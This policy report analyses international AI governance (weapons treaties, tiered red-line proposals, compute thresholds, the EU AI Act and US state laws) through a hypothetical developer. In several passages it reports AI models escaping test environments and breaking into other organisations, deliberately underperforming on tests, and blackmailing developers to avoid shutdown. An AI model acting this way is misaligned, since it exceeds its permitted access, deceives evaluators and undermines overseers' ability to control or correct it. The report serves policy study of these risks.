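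The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses the same method. It defines a chemical weapon to include any toxic chemical, however it is made, unless it is intended for permitted purposes, such as medicine, farming or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and quantity fit those purposes. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, described changing a drug-discovery model to favour toxic molecules. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and some apparently new compounds. The researchers made none of them and published the experiment as a warning, so it appears not to have breached the convention. If people planning an attack had run the same calculations, that could have been a first step in developing a weapon.

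Both treaties also require governments to restrict what private people and companies do. Under Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, each party must take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the banned activities on its territory and anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention more specifically requires each party to prohibit people and companies from doing what the convention forbids states to do, enact criminal laws for this purpose, and apply those laws to its own nationals abroad. If Ruvia has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, its criminal law must prohibit Brask's staff from developing a nerve agent, whether or not they use an AI model.

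AI developers already face a nearly universal minimum standard for this narrow set of activities. States created it through treaties, and Resolution 1540 extended similar duties to the few states that had not joined them.

### Help without intent

The Chemical Weapons Convention also forbids its parties to assist anyone "in any way" with prohibited activities and requires them to impose the same ban on companies. It does not specify what a helper must know, but national criminal laws usually do. For example, the main American offences on biological and chemical weapons apply to people who act "knowingly".

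Suppose a customer in another country uses Brask's model to solve a problem in making a nerve agent. An engineer at Brask who knew the plan and helped would be committing a crime under a law of this kind. If Brask's monitoring software had flagged the conversations and its managers had ignored the warning, a prosecutor would have at least an arguable case. But if Brask had never tested what the model knew about chemistry and did not monitor its customers, the customer would be guilty and Brask probably would not. A developer can therefore reduce its exposure to prosecution by learning less about its own model, when a baseline norm should encourage it to learn more. If Brask published the model for anyone to download, it might never learn of the misuse.

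The case against Ruvia is stronger than the case against Brask. A government that knew frontier models could help people make pathogens, and still required no safeguards, might struggle to show that it had taken "any necessary measures" to prevent biological weapons. On that reading, the convention already requires some testing and supervision of AI developers, though only for the danger of biological weapons. The wording supports this, as does the preamble, in which the parties declare themselves determined "to exclude completely the possibility" of such weapons, according to the text published by NTI, a security organisation. But each government decides for itself what is necessary, and the convention gives no court the power to correct it.

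### Membership, reach and verification

| | Framework Convention on AI | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | No, as of late October 2026 | Since 1975 | Since 1997 |
| Membership | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | 189 parties | 193 parties |
| Reach over companies | Each party chooses between the convention's own rules and other measures | Each party must prevent weapons work by anyone under its jurisdiction or control | Each party must prohibit weapons work by people and companies, and enact criminal laws |
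| Military activities | Excluded | Covered | Covered |
| Verification | Reports by the parties, a conference of the parties and national oversight bodies | No inspectorate; parties may consult each other or complain to the Security Council | Declarations, routine inspections of chemical plants and challenge inspections |

Negotiators spent years on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Without that protocol, a party that suspects another of using AI to design pathogens can take its complaint to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any action.

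The chemical treaty's inspectors have much stronger powers, but their routine work covers declared plants and listed substances. A new compound that a model proposed could be illegal as a weapon without appearing on any list. If the inspectors visited Brask's data centre, they would find no chemicals to sample, and they have no agreed method for examining a model.

Baker traces this convention to a 1990 accord between the United States and the Soviet Union, which included a pledge to work towards a global ban. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to start an AI treaty with two powers. But in 1990 the two countries were giving up an old weapon, whereas governments expect frontier AI to bring them economic and military advantages.

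### Risks outside all three treaties

Apart from their bans on biological and chemical weapons, the three treaties leave most of the dangers in baseline proposals to each government's discretion, or do not address them:

- **Cyberattacks.** Another Council of Europe treaty, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, had 76 parties when Rotenberg wrote. It obliges them to criminalise hacking and the supply of tools designed or adapted primarily for it. A general-purpose model like Brask's would not normally meet that description, even if it were very good at attacking power grids.
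- **Theft of models.** The framework convention mentions security only as one of the requirements a party could impose to make AI systems more reliable. The weapons conventions require states to control weapons, but not the models that might help someone design them.
- **Dangerous training runs.** No party has to license a large training run, warn other governments about it or stop it at a certain point.
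- **Military and intelligence systems.** Human rights law and humanitarian law still apply to these, but the AI convention does not. Baker's example is a malfunction in an AI system connected to nuclear command and control.
- **Loss of human control.** None of the three treaties expressly requires a developer to show that it can supervise, interrupt or shut down its system.

The last gap is the most serious for people who fear human extinction. Suppose Brask's model escapes from its test computers and keeps running elsewhere against the company's wishes. The weapons conventions would become relevant only if the model began helping to produce a banned weapon, which Ruvia would then have to try to prevent. The framework convention might apply earlier, if it was in force and Ruvia had joined it. A lawyer could argue that the research exemption did not cover such a risky test, because an escaped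 model could interfere with human rights. But Ruvia would still have wide discretion over how to respond, and might already have relied on Brask's voluntary precautions.

Baker points out that treaty rules that prohibit particular uses help against deliberate misuse but do not deal with a system that malfunctions or escapes control during a permitted use. He suggests that states could also regulate development itself, for example by requiring tests before release or notice to other governments before training begins.

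Going beyond the present treaties has some political support. The European Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution on AI in European integration. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that the resolution called for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with implications for global security.

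## Proposals for tiered norms with a narrow binding core

Tiered proposals would make rules binding only for a few dangers that could harm the whole world, and leave everything else to voluntary cooperation or to each government. A treaty that closed every gap in the existing ones would be long, and most governments would find something in it to refuse. Supporters of tiered proposals hope that nearly every state could accept a few binding rules.

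### The three-layer design

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), which the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva published in July 2026, describes the idea in detail. Its binding core would deal with frontier systems that escape human control and with people who use advanced AI to cause biological, cyber or military harm. The core would apply only to systems that exceed a compute threshold, somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and have also shown abilities well beyond the previous best.

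Outside the core, states and developers would cooperate voluntarily on technical matters such as shared testing methods, a common format for incident reports and standards for documenting models. Stauffacher expects them to cooperate because incompatible procedures are expensive. National governments would keep full control of everything else, including online content, data, public procurement and industrial policy.

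The design responds to the rise of "sovereign AI", many governments' wish to control their own AI. Stauffacher thinks this wish is only partly a problem. A government that wants its own data centres can still cooperate with others on safety. One that wants to train its own frontier models has more reason to resist outside limits, and one that insists on its own rules for everything fragments regulation further. He concludes that states should coordinate only where their national systems conflict.

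Under this design, Ruvia could decide for itself whether its schools use chatbots. But it would have to regulate Brask's model if the model qualified for the core, because the power cuts could happen in other countries. Other cases are harder to sort. Propaganda crosses borders easily, yet the design leaves content to national governments. The core includes military harm, although some governments at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons would not even accept the word "negotiate".

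### The bank analogy

Stauffacher's model is the regulation of large banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments kept their own supervisors and monetary policies but agreed, through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and the Financial Stability Board, on shared standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system. Those banks must hold extra capital, accept closer supervision and plan for their orderly closure. Regulators identify them using both figures and judgement, considering a bank's size, complexity, links to other banks and how easily others could take over its services. For AI, Stauffacher would combine a compute threshold with demonstrated capability.

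The analogy gives a sensible method for choosing whom to regulate, but it does not support a binding core. The Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force under its charter. Members commit to putting its standards into national law, and that law binds the banks. Stauffacher's precedent for a binding agreement is therefore soft law that national regulators apply quite faithfully. This might encourage someone who wants common rules without a treaty, but it does not show that states will accept a treaty if it is narrow enough.

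The subject matter also differs in several ways:

- Governments agreed on the bank rules after a crisis had shown them what a failure looked like and what it cost. The core is supposed to prevent the first AI disaster.
- Auditors can check a bank's size in its accounts. According to Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, AI companies define dangerous capabilities so differently that outsiders struggle to tell whether a model has reached one.
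- A small bank can usually fail without endangering the system, whereas a small, efficient model might be as dangerous as a large one.
- Authorities can close a failing bank over a weekend. If thieves copied Brask's model and shared it, no authority could close every copy.

Stauffacher admits that his design assumes AI infrastructure will stay civilian, stable and easy to find. Armed forces already use commercial cloud services, and attacks in June 2026 hit large data centres in the Gulf. Capable models are also starting to run on local devices, where there is no central site to inspect. He sees these developments as a reason to act quickly.

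### The Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks

Stauffacher credits his list of dangers to Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a 90-page report from a think tank in Mumbai. The group launched it in Geneva on 6 July 2026 and proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, with four risk categories:

- cyberattacks that AI systems automate, including dangers from AI in the warning and decision systems for nuclear weapons;
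- help with developing biological and chemical weapons;
- persuasion and manipulation on a large scale;
- irreversible loss of human control over highly autonomous systems.

ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) lists the safeguards that the group sees emerging in national rules, including assessing frontier models, testing them before deployment, protecting their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reporting incidents. But it describes the Compact's minimum safeguards as aimed at only two "ultimate dangers", weapons of mass destruction and irreversible loss of control.

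Supporters of a narrow core disagree about what it should contain. Stauffacher's version keeps cyberattacks, leaves out manipulation and adds military harm. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article first published in Forbes, proposes shared rules for all four categories. Brask's model, which can break into power grids, falls within Stauffacher's core but is probably not one of the two ultimate dangers.

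The Compact would also need several new institutions, according to Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026). States would agree on an accord defining unacceptable uses, a protocol with common standards, and an exchange for reports of incidents and near misses. A multilateral insurance facility would give developers a financial reason to meet safety standards. Both the developer and an independent overseer would have to approve the release of the most dangerous scientific models under a "two-key" system. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) calls the Compact a "light, coordinated framework". That fits the incident exchange, but an outside veto over model releases would be a heavy obligation for any government.

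The report's main factual claim is that the major powers are already moving towards the same safeguards. According to the GCSP article, South Korea's AI law and a Chinese standards framework both use roughly 10²⁶ FLOP as a reference point, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress aims for something comparable. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before release. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report safety incidents within about 72 hours, and the Compact report recommends the same period, according to The Free Press Journal.

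This evidence shows that governments have similar concerns, but it reveals less about which duties they would accept. The list mixes statutes with a draft bill, technical guidance and private policies. The example from the United Arab Emirates is the framework of one company, G42, and one of the Chinese examples comes from a research laboratory. The American order expressly rejects mandatory licensing. Nothing in the list suggests that a government acted because it thought international law required it to, so the list does little to establish a customary rule. Founding Fuel reports that the group itself describes AI safety governance as increasingly multipolar.

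US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Although this is a smaller item and was only an announcement, it may be the most promising because it involved the two governments whose agreement matters most.

### Sorting the red lines

Other proposals start from a list of prohibitions. Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asking governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. The campaign gives examples of red lines but does not endorse specific ones, because it wants scientists and diplomats to define them.

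IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing, proposes five red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks autonomously, or deceive their makers and regulators about any of this.

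Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed red lines and independent verification in a September 2026 speech to the Human Rights Council (Türk 2026, in *HRC63*). He said AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off is "too powerful".

Some rules in these lists prohibit people from using AI systems in certain ways, while others prohibit behaviours or abilities of the system itself. The proposals also include procedural duties, such as registering a training run. The ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence in the proposals and on recent diplomacy.

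| Proposed rule | Kind | Agreement among states | Whether outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI control over nuclear launch | Use | Strong between the US and China | Hardly at all, because the systems are secret |
| No killing without human control | Use | About 100 states want binding rules; major military powers oppose them | Poorly, since a weapon may work with or without an operator |
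| No social scoring or mass surveillance | Use | All UNESCO members adopted a non-binding text | Partly; laws are public, but secret systems are not |
| No help with weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Strong, because nearly all states already accept the weapons bans | Partly, through tests that are themselves sensitive |
| No serious cyberattacks by AI acting alone | Behaviour | Wide concern, but no shared limit | Partly, through tests |
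| No copying or self-improvement without approval | Behaviour | Support from scientists; little from governments so far | Partly; tests can find the ability but cannot rule it out |
| No deception of makers or regulators | Behaviour | As above | Poorly, because a deceptive system might pass the test |
| Immediate shutdown if control is lost | Behaviour | Little sign of a binding rule | Yes on the developer's computers; no once others have copies |
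| Registration of large training runs | Duty | Some national rules, with different thresholds | Fairly well, from chip and power use |
| Testing before release | Duty | Wide, but voluntary in the US | Easy to confirm that tests took place, harder to judge their quality |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Duty | Wide in principle | Partly, because a developer may hide an incident |

Bans on uses of AI have the longest diplomatic record. The Global Call notes that the American and Chinese heads of state agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans must be involved in major military decisions made by AI, according to the American account in Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work. Bans on uses would also do little about Brask, which built a dangerous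 model but has not used it to attack anyone. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) similarly points out that the prohibitions in the EU's AI Act all concern how people apply AI, not what a system can do.

Bans on behaviours would apply to Brask, but testers can more easily prove that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A tester who gets Brask's model to break into a simulated power grid has proved that it can. If the tester fails, a more skilled person might still succeed, or the model might have deliberately performed badly. ICT4Peace reports that researchers have already observed such underperformance in tests. Without the Beijing statement's ban on deception, nobody could rely on tests for the other red lines.

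The Beijing scientists would make developers prove, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* repeats this demand and specifies that developers must convince their domestic authorities. The demand is reasonable, but developers may not yet be able to meet it for loss of control. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) still lists methods for assessing that risk as a scientific priority. A strict burden of proof might therefore amount to a ban on frontier training, which many governments would not welcome, though some signatories would.

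Developers may also have crossed some lines already. The Next Web reports that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the AI company Hugging Face. That matches the first half of Türk's description of AI that is too powerful. If his formula had been law, the American government would have had to decide whether to shut down a leading company's system, which governments find harder than banning something nobody has built yet.

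States could more easily check compliance with procedural duties. A regulator can see whether Brask registered its training run, ran the required tests and reported a theft. Developers are also more willing to accept these duties. On 9 November 2026, the French presidency announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, had signed a text supporting independent evaluations, incident reporting and mechanisms for interrupting models. The announcement specified no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

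The best candidates for the lowest tier are therefore duties for developers to register large training runs, test for a short list of dangerous abilities, protect model weights, report serious incidents and keep a working way to interrupt their systems. States could add the existing weapons bans without much argument. Testers could use the banned behaviours to decide what to look for.

Under this minimum, Brask could complete every form, discover that its model can black out a city, and release it anyway. The tier would need at least one rule requiring developers to act on what they find, such as a duty to withhold a model until its safeguards are adequate. There is much less agreement on such a rule, because the American order rejects any requirement for prior clearance.

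### The threshold in numbers

A rule for frontier developers must define which systems count as frontier. For an ordinary language model, a common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

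6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta published the same figure. The next table adds rough estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Apertus, an open Swiss model, come from applying the formula to the sizes that their developers published. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters at a time, so the calculation counts only those.

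| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3 × 10²⁴ | No | No | No |
| Apertus 70B | 2025 | 6 × 10²⁴ | No | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | No |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | No |

The lower end of Stauffacher's range, 10²⁶ FLOP, would cover Grok 4, while the upper end, 10²⁷, would cover none of these models. Newer systems may have passed the higher figure, but leading developers rarely disclose how much computation they use. If Brask trained its model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the core would not cover it under either limit, regardless of the damage the model could do to a power grid.

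A fixed limit also weakens over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computation. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain each year. At a threefold gain each year, matching the performance of a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two.

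In two years, a developer that stayed just under a limit of 10²⁶ could build a model that would need about 9 × 10²⁶ today. To keep covering the same level of ability, regulators would have to lower the limit almost to 10²⁵, the figure in the EU's AI Act. At that rate, developers could match Grok 4 without reaching 10²⁶ about eighteen months after its release. Going from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ would take slightly more than two years of progress.

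Progress can be faster than average in individual cases. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released five months after Llama 3.1, matched or beat it on most of DeepSeek's tests while using less than a tenth of the computation. A company's own comparison deserves some caution, but the gap in computation is large.

Developers could also argue about which computation to count. If Brask trained its model partly on text written by a larger model, someone would have to decide whether to count the larger model's training too. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* suggests tracing all the computations on which a model's output depends. That would be thorough but would require records from other companies.

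Stauffacher recognises that a fixed threshold becomes a poorer guide to capability as methods improve, so he would have the UN's scientific panel on AI review it at regular intervals. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the effective limit would rise ninefold between reviews held every two years. The panel has no power to bind states, so either the treaty would have to give its findings legal effect or states would have to consent to each revision.

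His other safeguard is the capability test, but as he words it, the test would narrow the core further, because a system has to exceed the compute threshold and also show abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. An efficient model below the threshold is exempt even if it is dangerous. A developer that matched the most dangerous model in the world might be exempt too, because its system would not go well beyond the state of the art. Covering any system that met either condition would close both gaps, provided the capability test used a fixed level of danger instead of the previous state of the art. Regulators would then have to test many more models.

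### The access bargain

Most states have no frontier developer to regulate. According to Stauffacher, a UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. He expects such countries to reject a binding core if the leaders in AI appear to be preventing others from catching up. He therefore wants any treaty to include access to the technology.

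The precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and Article IV promised cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology. Stauffacher warns that many people in the Global South think the richer states never fully kept this promise. Access to AI would have to be "real, funded, and early".

He suggests that donors help countries adapt existing open models to their own languages, laws and health systems, which costs far less than training a new model. He also suggests that neighbouring countries share computing facilities that none could afford alone, and that development banks fund open models such as Apertus as public goods. He wants donors to finance electricity, internet connections and training as well, since donated chips are of little use without power or engineers.

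Some of this has political support. A summit in Barbados in November 2026 called for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The summit therefore addressed both parts of the bargain, though nobody has yet made one conditional on the other.

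A bargain needs a benefit that the other side can withhold. Anyone can already download an open model, including the Chinese ones that Stauffacher cites, so signing gives Ruvia no additional access to them. Regional computing facilities and development loans are better incentives because their providers can reserve them for parties to the treaty.

Openness may also conflict with the red lines. The Global Call's example of a shutdown rule would prohibit systems that nobody can immediately terminate once control is lost, and a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. There is no conflict yet for Apertus and models of similar size, which fall well below the proposed threshold. But such a rule would forbid the open access that some countries may want to the best models.

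States without frontier developers can offer access to their markets in return. ORF Middle East points out that the largest and fastest-growing groups of users are in countries such as India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. Under what the Strategic Foresight Group calls "demand-side governance", importing states would require safety assessments, certificates or insurance for AI systems sold in their markets, wherever the developer was based. Acting together, they might persuade a developer to meet conditions that its home state had not imposed.

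The bargain would be weakest with the governments that have the most to give up. The United States and China would have to regulate their own leading companies and would probably pay for much of the access. Ruvia, by contrast, hosts one frontier developer and has little else, so it might accept the core if the computing power and investment on offer were worth more than Brask's taxes.

### Consent to the core

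Stauffacher's first recommendation is to negotiate a binding international instrument, so the core would be a treaty that Ruvia could refuse to join. Putting a rule in the lowest tier describes its importance but does not change whom it binds. The access bargain offers states incentives to join, which would be unnecessary if they were already bound.

He replies, in effect, that a narrow core should be easy to accept because avoiding an outcome that would endanger every country does not meaningfully limit any one country's development. That is true of avoiding the outcome itself, but the duties a treaty would impose to prevent it could limit development. These include inspections, delayed releases and the disclosure of training runs to rivals. A government can sincerely want to avoid catastrophe and still doubt that its own developers are close to causing one.

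Greminger makes a more historical argument. Rival states have cooperated on the ozone layer, disease and nuclear proliferation, and in the past two years they have agreed on a UN convention against cybercrime and a treaty on ocean conservation. These examples show that agreement is possible in bad times, but most of them are treaties that each state was free to refuse.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a protocol that would sort AI by risk and prohibit the most dangerous kinds until adequate safety measures exist. A core group of states could adopt the protocol first, but it "should eventually apply universally". The group could not extend it to all other states by its own decision.

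The voluntary technical layer, which Stauffacher wants states and developers to build immediately, is one of two parts of the tiered proposals that could go ahead without a universal treaty. Shared tests and a common format for incident reports would give later negotiators something definite to refer to. According to the GCSP article, aviation, nuclear power and public health introduced incident reporting without waiting for treaties. But voluntary reporting was not enough for nuclear accidents, and after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states adopted a treaty requiring them to notify each other of such accidents.

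The other part is market access, which the Beijing scientists would make depend on an international audit of whether a country's regulations met common standards. Ruvia would remain legally free to leave Brask alone, but Brask might then have few places to sell its model. This would again depend on importing states, which would have to agree on the standards, trust the audit and turn away a product that their own businesses might want.

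## National laws that reach foreign developers

A government can set conditions on what companies sell in its own country without a treaty or other countries' agreement. The European Union, for example, applies its AI Act to foreign developers that supply models there. If Brask wants European customers, it has to follow European rules, even if Ruvia's parliament opposes those rules. Some people therefore believe that large markets can create a baseline by themselves.

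States already set safety rules for foreign cars and medicines, so this way of regulating is legally familiar. It also suits AI, because a developer cannot easily divide its safety work by country. Brask could show a warning label only to users in Europe, but if it tested its model for European customers and protected it against theft, people elsewhere would benefit too. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites EU privacy law as a precedent. Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted the EU's rules to keep their access to the European market, and the law influenced company policies or regulation in at least 120 countries.

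### What brings a foreign developer under the AI Act

Under Article 2, the AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is established and wherever its engineers and data centre are. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and other businesses can build it into their products. Placing it on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Brask would come under the Act if it sold access to a bank in Lisbon, but normally not if all its customers were in Ruvia.

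The Act reaches further for AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. It also covers foreign suppliers of AI systems if organisations in the EU use the systems' output, as 高 (2026) notes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching that threshold, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. A Brask model that took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train would fall under the presumption but outside Stauffacher's proposed core.

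The developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against attack.

The risks include loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These duties cover most of what the tiered proposals would put in their lowest tier, but a developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

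The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, and have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with €10 billion in sales could owe up to €300 million, while Brask, with sales of perhaps €100 million, could owe up to €15 million, or 15 percent of its sales.

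### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* to 24 August. Some requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Act has therefore already reached developers in China, which cannot yet sign the Council of Europe's convention.

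The first hard cases concern incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and similar ones at Anthropic, which disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to press reports relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

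On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had filed reports but that her officials still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with the software library RubyGems.

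In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. After four months, the Commission had obtained information from some of the world's most powerful developers but had not announced a breach or a fine.

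That record is too short to show whether the Act works. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the AI Office has only about 125 staff. According to an open letter that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results. Otherwise a developer could avoid those duties by underreporting the computation it used.

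### American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that bind frontier developers. Several leading companies are headquartered in California, so the state can regulate them without relying on their sales there. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
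|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million | As in California |
| Safety plan | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a plan and follow it | Publish a plan and follow it |
| Testing | Evaluation is compulsory | Explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk, and publish results | Similar to California |
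| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Theft of the model | Adequate protection is compulsory | Describe the protection in the plan | Describe the protection in the plan |
| Highest penalty | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The California and New York laws overlap with the EU's mainly on risk assessment and incident reporting. A developer that sells in all three places can use the same tests and the same incident team for all three. But the state laws mostly require the developer to explain its precautions and follow them, whereas the EU can also judge whether the precautions are good enough.

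California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrower, because loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore not qualify under that heading. But the state expressly requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

Neither law would cover a Brask model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both are also less secure than the EU's Act, because the US Congress could override them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

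### Certifying states instead of companies

The EU has to check foreign developers one by one. Trager and colleagues would instead have an international body check whether each state regulates its own developers properly. Their scheme would work in five steps:

1. A group of states creates an International AI Organization, which writes minimum standards with national regulators and companies.
2. Each state puts the standards into its own law. The proposal suggests licences for models above 10²⁴ FLOP, for companies that train with large amounts of computation, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.
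3. The organisation examines each state's laws and its ability to enforce them. If both are adequate, it certifies the state.
4. Certified states refuse products that involve AI from uncertified states. They can also stop exporting chips and models to those states.
5. After a transition period, a state must have these trade restrictions in its own law to keep its certificate.

The last step, which Trager and colleagues treat as optional, deals with a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing a state that breaks the rules is expensive, so each government hopes another will do it. Under this scheme, a government that kept trading with Ruvia would risk losing its own certificate. But if a very large market left, others might follow it rather than lose the trade.

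National regulators would inspect the companies, which reduces the risk that international staff learn the companies' secrets. A state too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, an option Ruvia might find attractive.

The model comes largely from aviation. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well states supervise their airlines. If the American regulator decides a country falls short, it can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, similarly publishes lists of states with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but they admit the task force's effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

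Trager and colleagues think the organisation would not need treaty powers, because the trade restrictions would be part of national law. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force without a treaty, although a treaty established the aviation agency. Participating governments would still have to agree on the standards and trust the organisation's verdicts.

The import ban would be hard to enforce because customs officers cannot see how a factory designed or made a product. The same difficulty stopped the Montreal Protocol's parties from banning goods made with controlled chemicals. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is also harder to control than physical goods.

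### Models that never reach the market

Rules that depend on sales leave a gap before the first sale. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model that is not yet on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's technical report, the model with the largest confirmed role in the break-in was a research model that the company used only internally.

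The Commission's answers on when a developer's duties apply do not quite match. It told Soares that they apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market.

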